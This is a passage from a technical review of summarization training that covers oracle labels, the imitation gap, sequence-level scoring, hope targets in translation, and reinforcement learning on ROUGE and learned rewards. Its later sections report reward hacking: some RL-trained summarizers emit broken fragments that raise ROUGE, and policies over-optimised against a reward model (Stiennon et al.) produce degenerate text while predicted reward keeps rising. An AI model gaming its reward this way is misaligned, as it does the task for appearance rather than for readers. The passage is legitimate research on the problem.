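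*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simple example. A student starts in the middle of a corridor, with the goal at one end or the other, and can see only the neighbouring squares. The teacher has the goal's location and always heads straight for it. The student is therefore told to go left half the time and right half the time, so it learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If an end comes into view ten squares from the start, a random walk takes 100 steps on average to reach that point, while walking in one direction takes ten.

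The sensible plan is to try one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the teacher never demonstrates this exploration. Likewise, the oracle in the highlight example never selects the general sentence, so its labels don't train the network to select it.

*RAIL* (2026) states that there is no imitation gap if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action does not depend on anything else the teacher observes. For a summarizer, the oracle would have to be the same for every reference that could accompany the article. This will seldom hold, because ROUGE depends on the exact words of the reference.

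Some recent training methods for language models also use a teacher with extra information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), a frozen copy of a model reads the worked solution to a problem and scores the answers of another copy, which sees only the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports an experiment in which the extra information lowered the scores of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, by up to 17% in relative terms. The review suggests that a teacher with the answer no longer hesitates. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly describes a loss of checking and self-correction.

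According to the review, the harm comes from the kind of information used rather than from self-distillation itself, and extra information can also help. The comparison with summarization is loose because these teachers score the student's own attempts, while oracle labels are fixed before training.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* tries to solve the problem by lowering the teacher's reward when the teacher's actions differ from an estimate of what the student would do. This pushes the teacher towards behaviour the student can copy.

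### Scoring sentences one at a time

A summarizer can select a bad combination of sentences even if it gives each one the right probability. Suppose each oracle has two sentences. One is either A or A′, which have nearly the same meaning, and the other is B, C or D.

| Sentence | Share of oracles that contain it |
|---|---|
| A | 50% |
| A′ | 50% |
| B | 40% |
| C | 30% |
| D | 30% |

A network that scores sentences separately and fits these labels perfectly gives its two highest scores to A and A′. A summary made from them repeats the same information, and no oracle contains both. A and B would be a better pair, but separate scores don't show which sentences occur together in an oracle.

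This failure occurs only when there is some uncertainty about which sentences are in the oracle. If the article determined them, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the top two sentences would be exactly the oracle. Scoring sentences separately would therefore do less harm with a more accurate network, though the improvement is limited because the network cannot see the reference.

Trigram blocking is an easy partial fix, since A and A′ probably share some wording. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching*, found that it helped a BERTSUM-type network on CNN/DailyMail but lowered the network's ROUGE-1 on PubMed from 41.05 to 38.81. They attribute the drop to long technical names, which a scientific summary may need to repeat.

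A fuller remedy is to choose sentences in sequence, so that picking A can lower the score of A′. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, built such an extractor on BERT and first trained it on greedy labels. It reached a ROUGE-1 of 42.29 on CNN/DailyMail, slightly below the 42.73 that Zhong and colleagues got by scoring sentences separately, without blocking. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result gives little reason to think that selecting in sequence is enough.

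Xu and Lapata point out that the labels come from a joint search, while the network has to predict them independently. They also offer a proof that training on OREO labels is equivalent to maximizing

E[ R(Y, S) · p(Y) ]

where E is now the average over the good selections Y, and p(Y) is the probability that the network assigns to exactly that selection. The proof doesn't hold in general, because it replaces a product of averages with an average of products.

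Training on OREO's labels doesn't always lead the network to the maximum of the objective. Suppose the oracle is equally likely to be sentence 1 alone or sentence 2 alone, and R is 1 for both. Before rescaling, the OREO labels are 0.5 and 0.5. A network that outputs those scores assigns each oracle a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the objective is 0.25. A network that outputs 1 and 0 assigns one oracle a probability of 1 and the other 0, so the objective is 0.5. OREO's experimental results don't depend on the proof. They are evidence that the labels work in practice, but they don't confirm the theory.

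### One answer among many near-ties

Oracle labels also don't show how close the other candidates came. In the Chikungunya story, the best extract scores 59.3. The next two score 57.5 and 57.2, and each is the best extract with one of its three sentences removed. Narayan and colleagues list 16 extracts that score at least 50, but only the highest-scoring one determines the labels.

The table shows how often five of the sentences appear in those 16 extracts. The last column gives the OREO formula's results for the same list.

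| What the sentence is about | Extracts containing it | Oracle label | OREO label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus is painful but not deadly | 16 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The virus has reached North Carolina | 7 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Other states have also reported cases | 5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| It is the state's first reported case | 5 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Where the virus is mainly found | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The sentence about other states has the label 1 and the one about the state's first case has the label 0, although they appear equally often. The sentence about the first case is arguably better, because the journalist's first highlight also mentions a first case.

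Narayan and colleagues argue that both usual labelling methods cause problems. Labelling sentences individually marks too many, and the network overfits, learning accidental features of the training articles. Labelling only the best set causes underfitting, where the network fails to learn the pattern properly even on the training data. They say this happens because training raises the probabilities of the few marked sentences and ignores the others. Bae and colleagues agree, and add that even optimal oracle labels would cause underfitting. Xu and Lapata call underfitting only a possible reason for the beam results.

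Underfitting is still a conjecture, based on the form of the loss. The usual test would be to compare a network's errors on training articles with its errors on new ones. Cross-entropy with yes-or-no labels also uses the unmarked sentences, pushing their scores towards 0 whether they were nearly chosen or irrelevant.

Over hundreds of thousands of articles, some of this noise may average out. If two kinds of sentence each win about half of their near-ties, a well-fitted network will score both at about 0.5, and more data or a better pretrained network should reduce the damage. The harm lasts when something unrelated to quality regularly decides the near-ties. In the Chikungunya story, the label was partly due to F1's bias towards short sentences, which a better network would learn more accurately.

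### Good sentences that make a worse set

Zhong and colleagues measured how often the best summary contains sentences with unimpressive individual scores. A candidate summary's sentence-level score is the average ROUGE of its sentences, each compared separately with the reference, and its summary-level score is the ROUGE of the whole summary. They call a candidate a "pearl-summary" if another candidate has a higher sentence-level score but a lower summary-level score.

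The oracle for the Chikungunya story is a pearl-summary. Its three sentences score 54.5, 21.2 and 13.4 individually, an average of 29.7. Replacing the lowest-scoring one, about other states, with the long sentence about where the virus is found, which scores 35.6, raises the average to 37.1. But the score of the whole extract falls from 59.3 to 54.2.

For each CNN/DailyMail article, Zhong and colleagues considered every set of three sentences from the ten highest-scoring, which gives 120 candidate summaries. Choosing the three sentences with the highest individual scores finds the best summary for only 18.9% of articles. For the other 81%, the best summary is a pearl, meaning that another candidate has a higher sentence-level score. A pearl may still rank second out of 120, so the 81% figure sounds worse than it is. If sentence-level and summary-level scores were unrelated, the best summary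 would rank first by sentence-level score for fewer than 1% of articles. Zhong and colleagues estimate that finding the best sets would add at most 4.7 ROUGE points on CNN/DailyMail, and less on datasets with much shorter or longer summaries.

The pearl count is strongest as evidence against labelling sentences individually. BERTSUM is trained on sets of sentences, not on each sentence's individual ROUGE, so it could in principle give the sentence about other states a high score.

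More direct evidence comes from MatchSum, which Zhong and colleagues built to score whole summaries. For CNN/DailyMail, a BERTSUM-type network first narrows each article to five sentences, and MatchSum then forms all 20 possible sets of two or three sentences. A second network turns the article and each set into vectors and picks the set whose vector is most similar to the article's. Training teaches this network to place sets with higher ROUGE closer to the article than sets with lower ROUGE. The table gives ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail.

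| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, no blocking | 39.20 |
| Separate scores, trigram blocking | 39.56 |
| Separate scores, blocking, larger BERT | 39.90 |
| Separate scores, blocking, OREO labels | 39.96 |
| MatchSum | 40.38 |
| Best of MatchSum's candidates | 47.22 |

MatchSum, using the smaller BERT, outperformed scoring sentences separately with the larger one. To see where the improvement came from, Zhong and colleagues divided the test articles into fifths by how highly the best summary ranked on sentence-level score. MatchSum gained 0.49 points in the fifth where the best summary ranked highest and 1.57 points in the fifth where it ranked lowest. The trend was similar on WikiHow, but MatchSum did poorly in the hardest fifth of XSum.

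These results support the idea that scoring sentences separately lowers the summary's score, but the effect is modest. MatchSum gained 1.18 points over separate scoring without blocking, about 15% of the distance to the best of its own candidates. Although it can judge sets of sentences as wholes, it still falls 6.84 points short of that best candidate. The remaining gap must come from imperfect judgement of the article or from not having access to the reference summary, and the experiment can't separate the two.

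Xu and Lapata instead see MatchSum's success as evidence that greedy labels still cause underfitting in pretrained networks. MatchSum's gains are larger on articles where individually good sentences don't form a good set, which fits the set-based explanation better, though both explanations could be true.

### Choosing a target the learner can reach

Machine translation researchers ran into a similar problem years earlier. Their standard metric is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences, usually of one to four words, a translation shares with a human reference. A human reference gets a perfect score, so it seems the obvious training target.

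Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues tested this in *An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (2006) by translating parliamentary proceedings from French to English. Their system built each translation from phrases and scored it by adding up the weights of its features, such as particular phrase pairs. For each training sentence, the system raised the weights of the features in a target translation and lowered the weights of those in its own output.

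"Bold updating" trained the system towards the reference translation itself, skipping any sentence whose reference the system could not produce. "Local updating" trained it towards whichever of its own top translations had the highest BLEU. Bold updating reached a BLEU of 80 on the training sentences, compared with 40 for local updating, but it did worse on new sentences. It scored 33.5 to local updating's 34.7 when the system could swap neighbouring phrases, and 34.3 to 34.6 when it could not.

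Bold updating also had less data, because the phrase-swapping system could produce only 1,601 of the 5,000 references. To test whether this mattered, Liang and colleagues tried a hybrid that used the reference where possible and a local target otherwise. It scored 33.6, so missing data wasn't the main cause. They argued that the system sometimes reached a correct translation through incorrect steps, and training then reinforced those steps.

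*Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models* (Chiang, 2012) gives the example of an Arabic sentence that literally means "A piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel,' blocked his throat." The reference translation is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." A system could produce the reference using two bad rules, one translating the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel" and the other translating the Arabic for "pretzel" as "became lodged in". Training towards that output would strengthen both rules. The literal translation has a lower BLEU score but would be a better target.

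Chiang's solution is a "hope" target, the translation with the highest value of the model's own score minus its loss, where the loss measures how far its BLEU falls short of the reference's. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Translation | Model's score | Loss | Score minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, through bad rules | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Literal translation | −4 | 3 | −7 |
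| Current output | −2 | 8 | −10 |

The literal translation is chosen because it improves on the current output and is still fairly easy for the model to produce. If the loss were weighted five times as heavily, the values would be −10, −19 and −42, and the reference would be chosen instead. Chiang tried several such weights and found that heavier ones generally gave faster progress at first but a lower final BLEU on development data. He concluded that the translation with the highest BLEU is not in general the right target.

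Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Max-Violation Perceptron and Forced Decoding for Scalable MT Training*, argued that the cause was instead search error. A translation program discards low-scoring partial translations as it works, and it may discard the start of the reference even though the complete reference would have scored higher than the final output. Bold updating then raises weights that already favour the reference and leaves the search error in place. In their Chinese-to-English experiments, more than half of the bold updates were of this kind, even when the program kept 30 partial translations at each step.

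They instead updated the weights at the point in the sentence where the reference scored furthest below its competitors. With this change, training towards the exact reference worked better than local updating. On a larger Chinese-to-English dataset, it beat MERT, the standard tuning method, by 2.0 BLEU on test sentences. Some of that lead came from the number of features, since MERT used 11 and the new method used 23 million. The new method also trained only on references, or opening parts of references, that the system could produce.

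This shows that a flaw in the learning procedure can make a good target look bad, so it is a mistake to blame the target too quickly. That particular flaw can't explain the beam-label results, because BERTSUM scores every sentence and discards nothing along the way.

Hope targets later spread to imitation learning, where a program learns a series of decisions by copying an oracle. *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (He, Daumé and Eisner, 2012) gives two reasons why an oracle may be hard to copy. The learner may be unable to represent the oracle's behaviour, or it may lack information that the oracle has. A summarizer that scores sentences separately and cannot see the reference has both problems.

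The test case was a classifier that incurs a penalty for each piece of information it acquires about an example before deciding which class the example belongs to. The oracle has access to the correct class, so from the first step it can select information that favours the right answer. At that step the examples look almost the same to the learner, so it cannot predict the oracle's choice.

He and colleagues replaced the oracle with a "coach" that recommends the action with the highest value of

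λ × (the learner's score for the action) − (the action's loss)

In the first round, the learner has no preferences yet, so λ is 0 and the coach follows the oracle. After that, λ starts at 1 and shrinks with each round, so the coach's advice gradually moves back towards the oracle's. On three datasets (radar signals, handwritten digits and image segments), coaching beat ordinary imitation in almost all settings but still fell well short of the oracle.

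They also proved a bound on the learner's total loss over T decisions:

learner's loss ≤ oracle's loss + uTε + a constant

Here u limits the harm a single wrong decision can do, and ε is the lowest average training loss that the learner can reach on the coach's targets. Ordinary imitation has the same bound, with ε measured on the oracle's targets. Coaching therefore has the better guarantee only if its targets are easier to learn, and the bound guarantees little if neither set can be learned well.

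Coaching would not solve the problem of the three journalists. After a first round on oracle labels, the learner's score for the general sentence is 0, so the coach would select a specialist sentence with a higher ROUGE instead. Starting from OREO labels would work better, because the learner would already score the general sentence above the specialist ones, and the coach would select it until λ became too small.

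## Training on ROUGE itself, and what readers made of the results

A summarizer trained without labels to raise its average ROUGE could in principle solve the problem of the three journalists. The general sentence has the highest average score, so the training would favour it even though oracle labels never mark it.

From 2017 to 2020, several research groups used reinforcement learning to train summarizers directly on ROUGE. In clean comparisons, extractive systems gained about half a ROUGE point or less. Abstractive systems gained several points, but readers rated some of their summaries far below those the same network produced before reinforcement learning.

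### ROUGE as a reward

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, using the gradient of the loss to estimate the effect of each adjustment. ROUGE has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the network's choice of words, and therefore the score, unchanged. Occasionally a word changes and the score jumps.

Policy-gradient methods get round this by averaging over all the summaries that the network might produce. They treat the network as a policy, a probability distribution p(y) over summaries y, and maximize the average reward

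E[ r(y) ] = Σ p(y) r(y)

where r(y) is the ROUGE of summary y. The probabilities change smoothly with the weights, even though r doesn't. Since ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), where ∇ stands for the gradient, it follows that

∇E[ r(y) ] = E[ r(y) ∇log p(y) ]

The right side is an average over the network's own summaries, so the REINFORCE algorithm can estimate it by sampling. The algorithm draws a summary, scores it against the reference, and adjusts the weights to raise the summary's log-probability in proportion to the score.

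ROUGE is never negative, so plain REINFORCE raises the probability of bad summaries too, only by less. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes learning steadier, because summaries that score below the baseline then become less likely. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a "self-critical" baseline, which is the score of the network's own default output. For each article x, the network produces one summary yˢ by drawing every word at random from its probabilities, and another, ŷ, by taking the most probable word each time. The loss is

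L_RL = ( r(ŷ) − r(yˢ) ) Σₜ log p(yₜˢ | y₁ˢ, …, yₜ₋₁ˢ, x)

Suppose the default summary scores 0.40. If the random one scores 0.45, the factor in front is −0.05, and lowering the loss makes the random summary more probable. If the random one scores 0.30, the factor is +0.10, and lowering the loss makes it less probable. Every word in the random summary gets the same factor, including words that did not affect the score.

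### Small gains for extractive systems

In 2018, Narayan and colleagues used REINFORCE to train an extractive system called Refresh. An article has so many possible extracts that an untrained network would rarely sample a good one. They therefore listed the extracts with the highest ROUGE in advance and drew training samples from the top five for CNN articles and the top 15 for Daily Mail articles, rather than from the network's output.

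This shortcut makes the method resemble training on labels. Suppose each listed extract is equally likely to be drawn and the network scores sentences separately. The loss is then lowest when a sentence's score equals the total ROUGE of the listed extracts that contain it, divided by the total ROUGE of all the listed extracts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the raw OREO label that Xu and Lapata proposed years later. For the top five extracts of the Chikungunya story, the sentence about the virus being painful should score 1.00 and the one about North Carolina 0.60. The sentences about other states and the state's first case should both score 0.40, although their oracle labels were 1 and 0 respectively.

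Refresh scored barely higher on ROUGE than copying an article's opening sentences, but readers saw a large difference. Five people ranked summaries of 20 articles. In a separate test, participants tried to answer 71 questions about the same articles after reading only a summary. The table also includes an abstractive system from 2017.

| System | ROUGE-L | Ranked first | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
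| Opening sentences | 36.2 | 11% | 36% |
| Abstractive system | 36.4 | 14% | 29% |
| Refresh | 36.6 | 35% | 66% |

Readers ranked the journalists' highlights first 39% of the time, not significantly more often than Refresh. Narayan and colleagues suggest that answering questions is closer to what readers need, while ROUGE only captures surface similarity. That may be so, but they wrote the questions from the same highlights that ROUGE uses, so a gap of 30 percentage points in question answering is surprising next to a gap of 0.4 in ROUGE. The ROUGE scores cover the whole test set, while the reader studies cover only 20 articles, on which Refresh may have done unusually well.

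Neither study shows that reinforcement learning was responsible. An earlier network trained with cross-entropy scored only 32.2 on ROUGE-L, but it learned from labels for individual sentences, so the loss was not its only difference from Refresh. The readers did not see the earlier network's summaries.

Bae and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2019. They trained their BERT extractor on greedy labels, then continued with reinforcement learning on the ROUGE-L of the whole summary. One score at the end gives little guidance about which sentence helped, so they rewarded each pick with the change it made:

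rₜ = R(first t sentences) − R(first t − 1 sentences)

Using the mean ROUGE scores from the Chikungunya story, picking the best three sentences in turn would add 54.5, 3.0 and 1.8, for a final score of 59.3. The network could also choose to stop, so it didn't have to pad a summary to a fixed number of sentences.

The extra training raised the extractor's ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail from 38.63 to 39.11. The gain was larger in the full system, where a second network rewrites the chosen sentences and a reranking step reduces repetition. There, ROUGE-L rose from 38.51 to 39.64. A simpler reward, which compared each rewritten sentence with one reference sentence instead of scoring the whole summary, achieved most of this gain, reaching 39.31 with reranking. Without reranking, the two rewards produced nearly equal scores of 38.41 and 38.44.

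MatchSum, the system that scores whole candidate summaries, learns from ROUGE without random sampling. It has only 20 candidates per CNN/DailyMail article, so it can compare them all. Zhong and colleagues rank the candidates by ROUGE and, for candidate i and a lower-ranked candidate j, use the loss

max( 0, f(j) − f(i) + 0.01 × (j − i) )

where f is the similarity between a candidate's vector and the article's. The loss reaches zero once the better candidate leads by 0.01 for every place between them. Unlike oracle labels, this loss therefore asks for only a small difference in score between near-ties. A second loss of the same kind favours the reference over every candidate.

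The greedy oracle scores 48.87 on ROUGE-L, so readers can roughly compare how much of the gap between system and oracle each method closed. The second row is another BERT-based extractor that Zhong and colleagues list.

| Change to the system | Before | After | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Bae) | 38.63 | 39.11 | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning (another extractor) | 38.69 | 38.85 | 2% |
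| Trigram blocking | 39.20 | 39.56 | 4% |
| MatchSum | 39.20 | 40.38 | 12% |

Trigram blocking, which involves no training, did about as well as reinforcement learning. MatchSum closed 30% of the distance on WikiHow, 13% on Multi-News and 5% on PubMed. These shares understate what the methods achieved, because no system can close the part of the distance that comes from not seeing the reference. Zhong and colleagues think reinforcement learning added so little because the networks still picked sentences one at a time.

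Training on greedy labels and then with reinforcement learning was still in use in September 2026, when Rittikar and Ramanna trained LexLattice, their summarizer of European legal acts, this way. The first round, a warm start on the labels, teaches the network to give sensible scores. In the second round, the network draws four extracts from each act, and the baseline for each extract is the mean reward of the other three. Because the network draws the extracts itself, under the same length limit as at test time, the training matches the final task more closely than it did in Refresh.

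The second round helped more in French than in English, adding 1.55 to ROUGE-L, though French ROUGE-1 fell from 58.75 to 58.62. BERTScore, which was not part of the reward, rose by 1.13 in English and 2.77 in French. This suggests the gains did not come only from matching more words, although BERTScore compares the extract with the same reference. Arranging the paragraphs in a grid that follows the act's sections, instead of in one long sequence, raised ROUGE-L more, by 3.41 in English and 2.25 in French. All of these results come from a single training run per system.

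### Fragments that score well

An abstractive system chooses every word, so it has far more ways than an extractive system to raise ROUGE without helping readers.

Paulus and colleagues found this with a small recurrent network, a type now long outdated in summarization. They first trained it with the usual supervised method, predicting each word of the reference summary from the words before it. They saw two weaknesses in this method. The network always has the correct earlier words during training but has to build on its own output at test time, so errors accumulate. The loss also penalizes any wording that differs from the reference, even a good paraphrase. They hoped reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L would help with both.

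They then trained one model with the self-critical loss alone and another with a mix of the self-critical and supervised losses. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
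| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Pure reinforcement learning gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the lowest ratings. The usual fault was a string of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary of a story about Formula 1 drivers at the Bahrain Grand Prix starts with two good sentences about Jenson Button missing the race, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised network's summary and 44.00 for the mixed one's.

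The fragments score because ROUGE-1 counts every matching word. According to the reference, Hamilton out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The summary has "Lewis Hamilton has", "out-qualified" and "finished ahead of" in separate fragments and credits the achievement to Button, but those words still count towards its score.

A fragment can raise a summary's F1 even if few of its words match the reference. Adding words raises F1 whenever the fraction of them that match is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, more than one word in five is enough. For example, a 40-word summary that shares 18 words with a 50-word reference has an F1 of 36/90, or 0.40. Adding three words raises it to 42/93, or 0.45, if all three match, and to 38/93, or 0.41, if only one does. ROUGE-L also requires the matches to be in the same order as in the reference, but short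 phrases can often do this.

The threshold is even lower with ROUGE-2. At a typical score of 0.16, adding a fragment raises the score if more than 8% of its word pairs match. This may explain why summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and often broke off in mid-sentence, when Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward.

The mixed loss combines the two kinds of training:

L_mixed = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML

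Here L_ML is the supervised loss and γ is 0.9984, so the reinforcement loss has 624 times the weight, partly to offset a difference in the losses' sizes. The supervised loss discourages stray words such as "And." because journalists' highlights rarely continue that way. Compared with pure reinforcement learning, mixing the two losses lowered ROUGE-L by 2.18 points and raised readability by 2.86 points.

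The ROUGE scores were partly consistent with the raters' judgements, since the mixed network did better than the supervised one on both. The mixed network also scored slightly higher than the pure one on ROUGE-2, which was not the reward.

But a mixed loss isn't always enough. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a stronger network. The paper describes all its reinforcement-trained systems as using a mixed loss, but gives the weight only for those with rewards other than ROUGE-L. With ROUGE-L as the reward, ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, while readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10. The summaries often opened sensibly and then turned into meaningless text. ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30, so in this case the problem was visible in a related metric outside the reward.

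They also tried rewards based on answering questions. Their program blanks out names in the article to make questions, and a separate model tries to answer them from the summary. A summary scores well if the answers overlap with the correct ones and if the model gives the correct ones a high probability. Garbled text makes the answers harder to find, so the reward partly reflects readability. The reward also needs no reference summary.

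Scialom and colleagues combined these two scores with ROUGE-L, with equal weights or with weights fitted to the ratings Paulus's team had collected. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 other articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised network) | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
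| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, with test articles added | 42.74 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Journalists' highlights | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

All the rewards that included questions improved relevance significantly over the supervised network, but raised ROUGE-1 much less than ROUGE-L alone had. With fitted weights, readability stayed about the same. Relevance was highest when the system was also trained on the test articles, without their references. That is legitimate when someone has a fixed batch of documents to summarize, but the result is weaker evidence of how the system would do on new ones.

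### Biomedical answers that scored low

The opposite happened in BioASQ, an annual contest in which systems answer biomedical questions from snippets of research abstracts. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (Mollá, 2018) describes five systems entered in each of the contest's five rounds. One, trained by reinforcement learning, went through the first 20 sentences in order, decided whether to keep each one, and received the ROUGE score of the finished answer as its reward.

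That system had the lowest ROUGE recall of the five in every round. The human scores came out later, and Mollá and Jones (2019), in *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering*, noticed that they reversed the picture. These are averages over the five rounds:

| System | ROUGE recall | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network scoring each sentence | 0.56 | 4.01 |
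| Simpler regression on each sentence | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Opening sentences | 0.50 | 4.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 4.06 |

The human ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the ROUGE ranking, but the human scores span only 0.05 points. The reinforcement-trained system came first in one round and tied for first in another. This suggests its answers were about as good as the others', despite its much lower ROUGE score.

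Recall is probably the cause, since it favours long answers. The other four systems returned a fixed number of sentences for each question type, from two to six, while the reinforcement-trained system chose its own number. In earlier contests, Mollá and Jones found almost no relation between recall and human scores within a round, but a clear one for precision and F1. The result is therefore evidence against recall more than against ROUGE in general.

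Their follow-up work also shows how unstable this kind of training can be. Two runs of the same 2019 setup reached ROUGE scores of 0.238 and 0.274. This difference, 3.6 points on the usual scale, is several times the gain from reinforcement learning in the BERT-based extractors. The extractors started from well-trained networks, which should make them steadier, but a gain of half a point in a single run is still weak evidence that reinforcement learning helped.

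### How much small rating studies can tell

Some of the reader studies above are large enough to detect a severe drop in quality but too small to rank good systems. Suppose a system's average rating varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 articles per system, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 0.28. The fall in readability that Paulus and colleagues measured, 2.58 points, is about nine times as large. The mixed network's improvement over the supervised one, 0.28 points, could easily be chance. Comparing systems on the same articles makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but Paulus and colleagues report no error margins.

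Smaller studies can detect even less. For each of 20 articles, Bae and colleagues asked three people to rank summaries from three systems, giving them 2, 1 or 0 points. Their own system got 66 points for relevance and the others got 58 and 56. If the raters had ranked at random, each system would have averaged 60 points with a standard deviation of about 6, so these results are well within the range of chance. Adding more raters would not fix this, because the 20 articles might still not be typical.

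The raters scored readability and relevance, which don't directly test whether a summary is true. In the Formula 1 story, the mixed network made Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense, and the supervised network added a claim about Azerbaijan that is not in the reference. A rater who didn't check the article closely could still give either summary a decent score. Ratings from different studies are also not comparable. Scialom's raters gave a supervised network 5.82 for relevance, while Paulus's raters gave 7.14 to a network with a lower ROUGE score.

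### ROUGE against a learned reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more human judgements, about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the labellers, answered their questions and kept checking their work. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

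The comparisons served to train a reward model, a network that gives each summary a number. For a pair in which people preferred summary A to summary B, its loss is

−log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ turns the difference into a probability. A lead of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Reinforcement learning then trained a language model to maximize

r(y) − β log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

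where p₀ is the supervised model from which training started. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model. With β at 0.05, a summary that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.12.

People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the posts' authors. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries. But the models trained on human feedback scored slightly below the supervised ones on ROUGE. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, ROUGE and human judgements both favoured the models trained on human feedback over those trained only to imitate Reddit summaries.

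Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the reward models as targets using best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and had people compare it with the reference summary. As n grew, the summaries selected using ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those selected using any of the reward models, peaked at a substantially lower preference rate, and then got worse much faster. This happened even though ROUGE scores were calculated using the reference summary and the reward models' scores were not.

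They also measured how often labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score, using pairs of summaries from the same model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Agreement with a labeller | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |
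| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |

ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences only weakly when they compared the supervised models' summaries, and no better than chance when they compared the best model's. Part of this drop came from the comparisons being harder, since the labellers also agreed less with one another. But the reward model still did better than chance on these pairs, as did simply choosing the longer summary.

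On news, part of the problem was the reference summaries. Labellers rated CNN/DailyMail highlights 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. After adjusting for length, the opening sentences scored 5.68, still no worse than the highlights. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the highlights were rated far below the opening sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because journalists write them for someone who has already seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that was not in the article. On such articles, a system that writes a better summary than the journalist's can receive a lower ROUGE score for it.

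The reward model tended to score long summaries higher, and in about 42% of cases it scored a post's title printed twice above the title printed once. To see what happens when policies are optimised too strongly against such a model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of them against an earlier version, with smaller and smaller penalties for moving away from the supervised model. As the penalties shrank, people at first liked the summaries more, then liked them less while the predicted reward kept rising.

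One of these policies had a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 for the recommended models. Its summary of a post about a password left on a work computer began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and continued with a request for help written in slang and misspellings. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a gymnastics hobby followed nearly the same template. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, as the fragments in the Formula 1 summary had.

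## How well metrics agree with people, and what optimisation does to the agreement

To validate a metric, researchers ask people to rate a set of summaries and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines two versions of this calculation. System-level correlation compares summarizers' average metric scores with their average human ratings. Summary-level correlation compares metric scores with human ratings across different summaries of the same document, then averages the correlations over documents.

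A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the summary level, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose system A's summary is better than system B's by 0.2 points on every article, and the metric scores each summary with a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single article, A gets the higher score only 56% of the time. Over 100 articles the errors mostly cancel, and A has the higher average 92% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) found this kind of error in machine translation.

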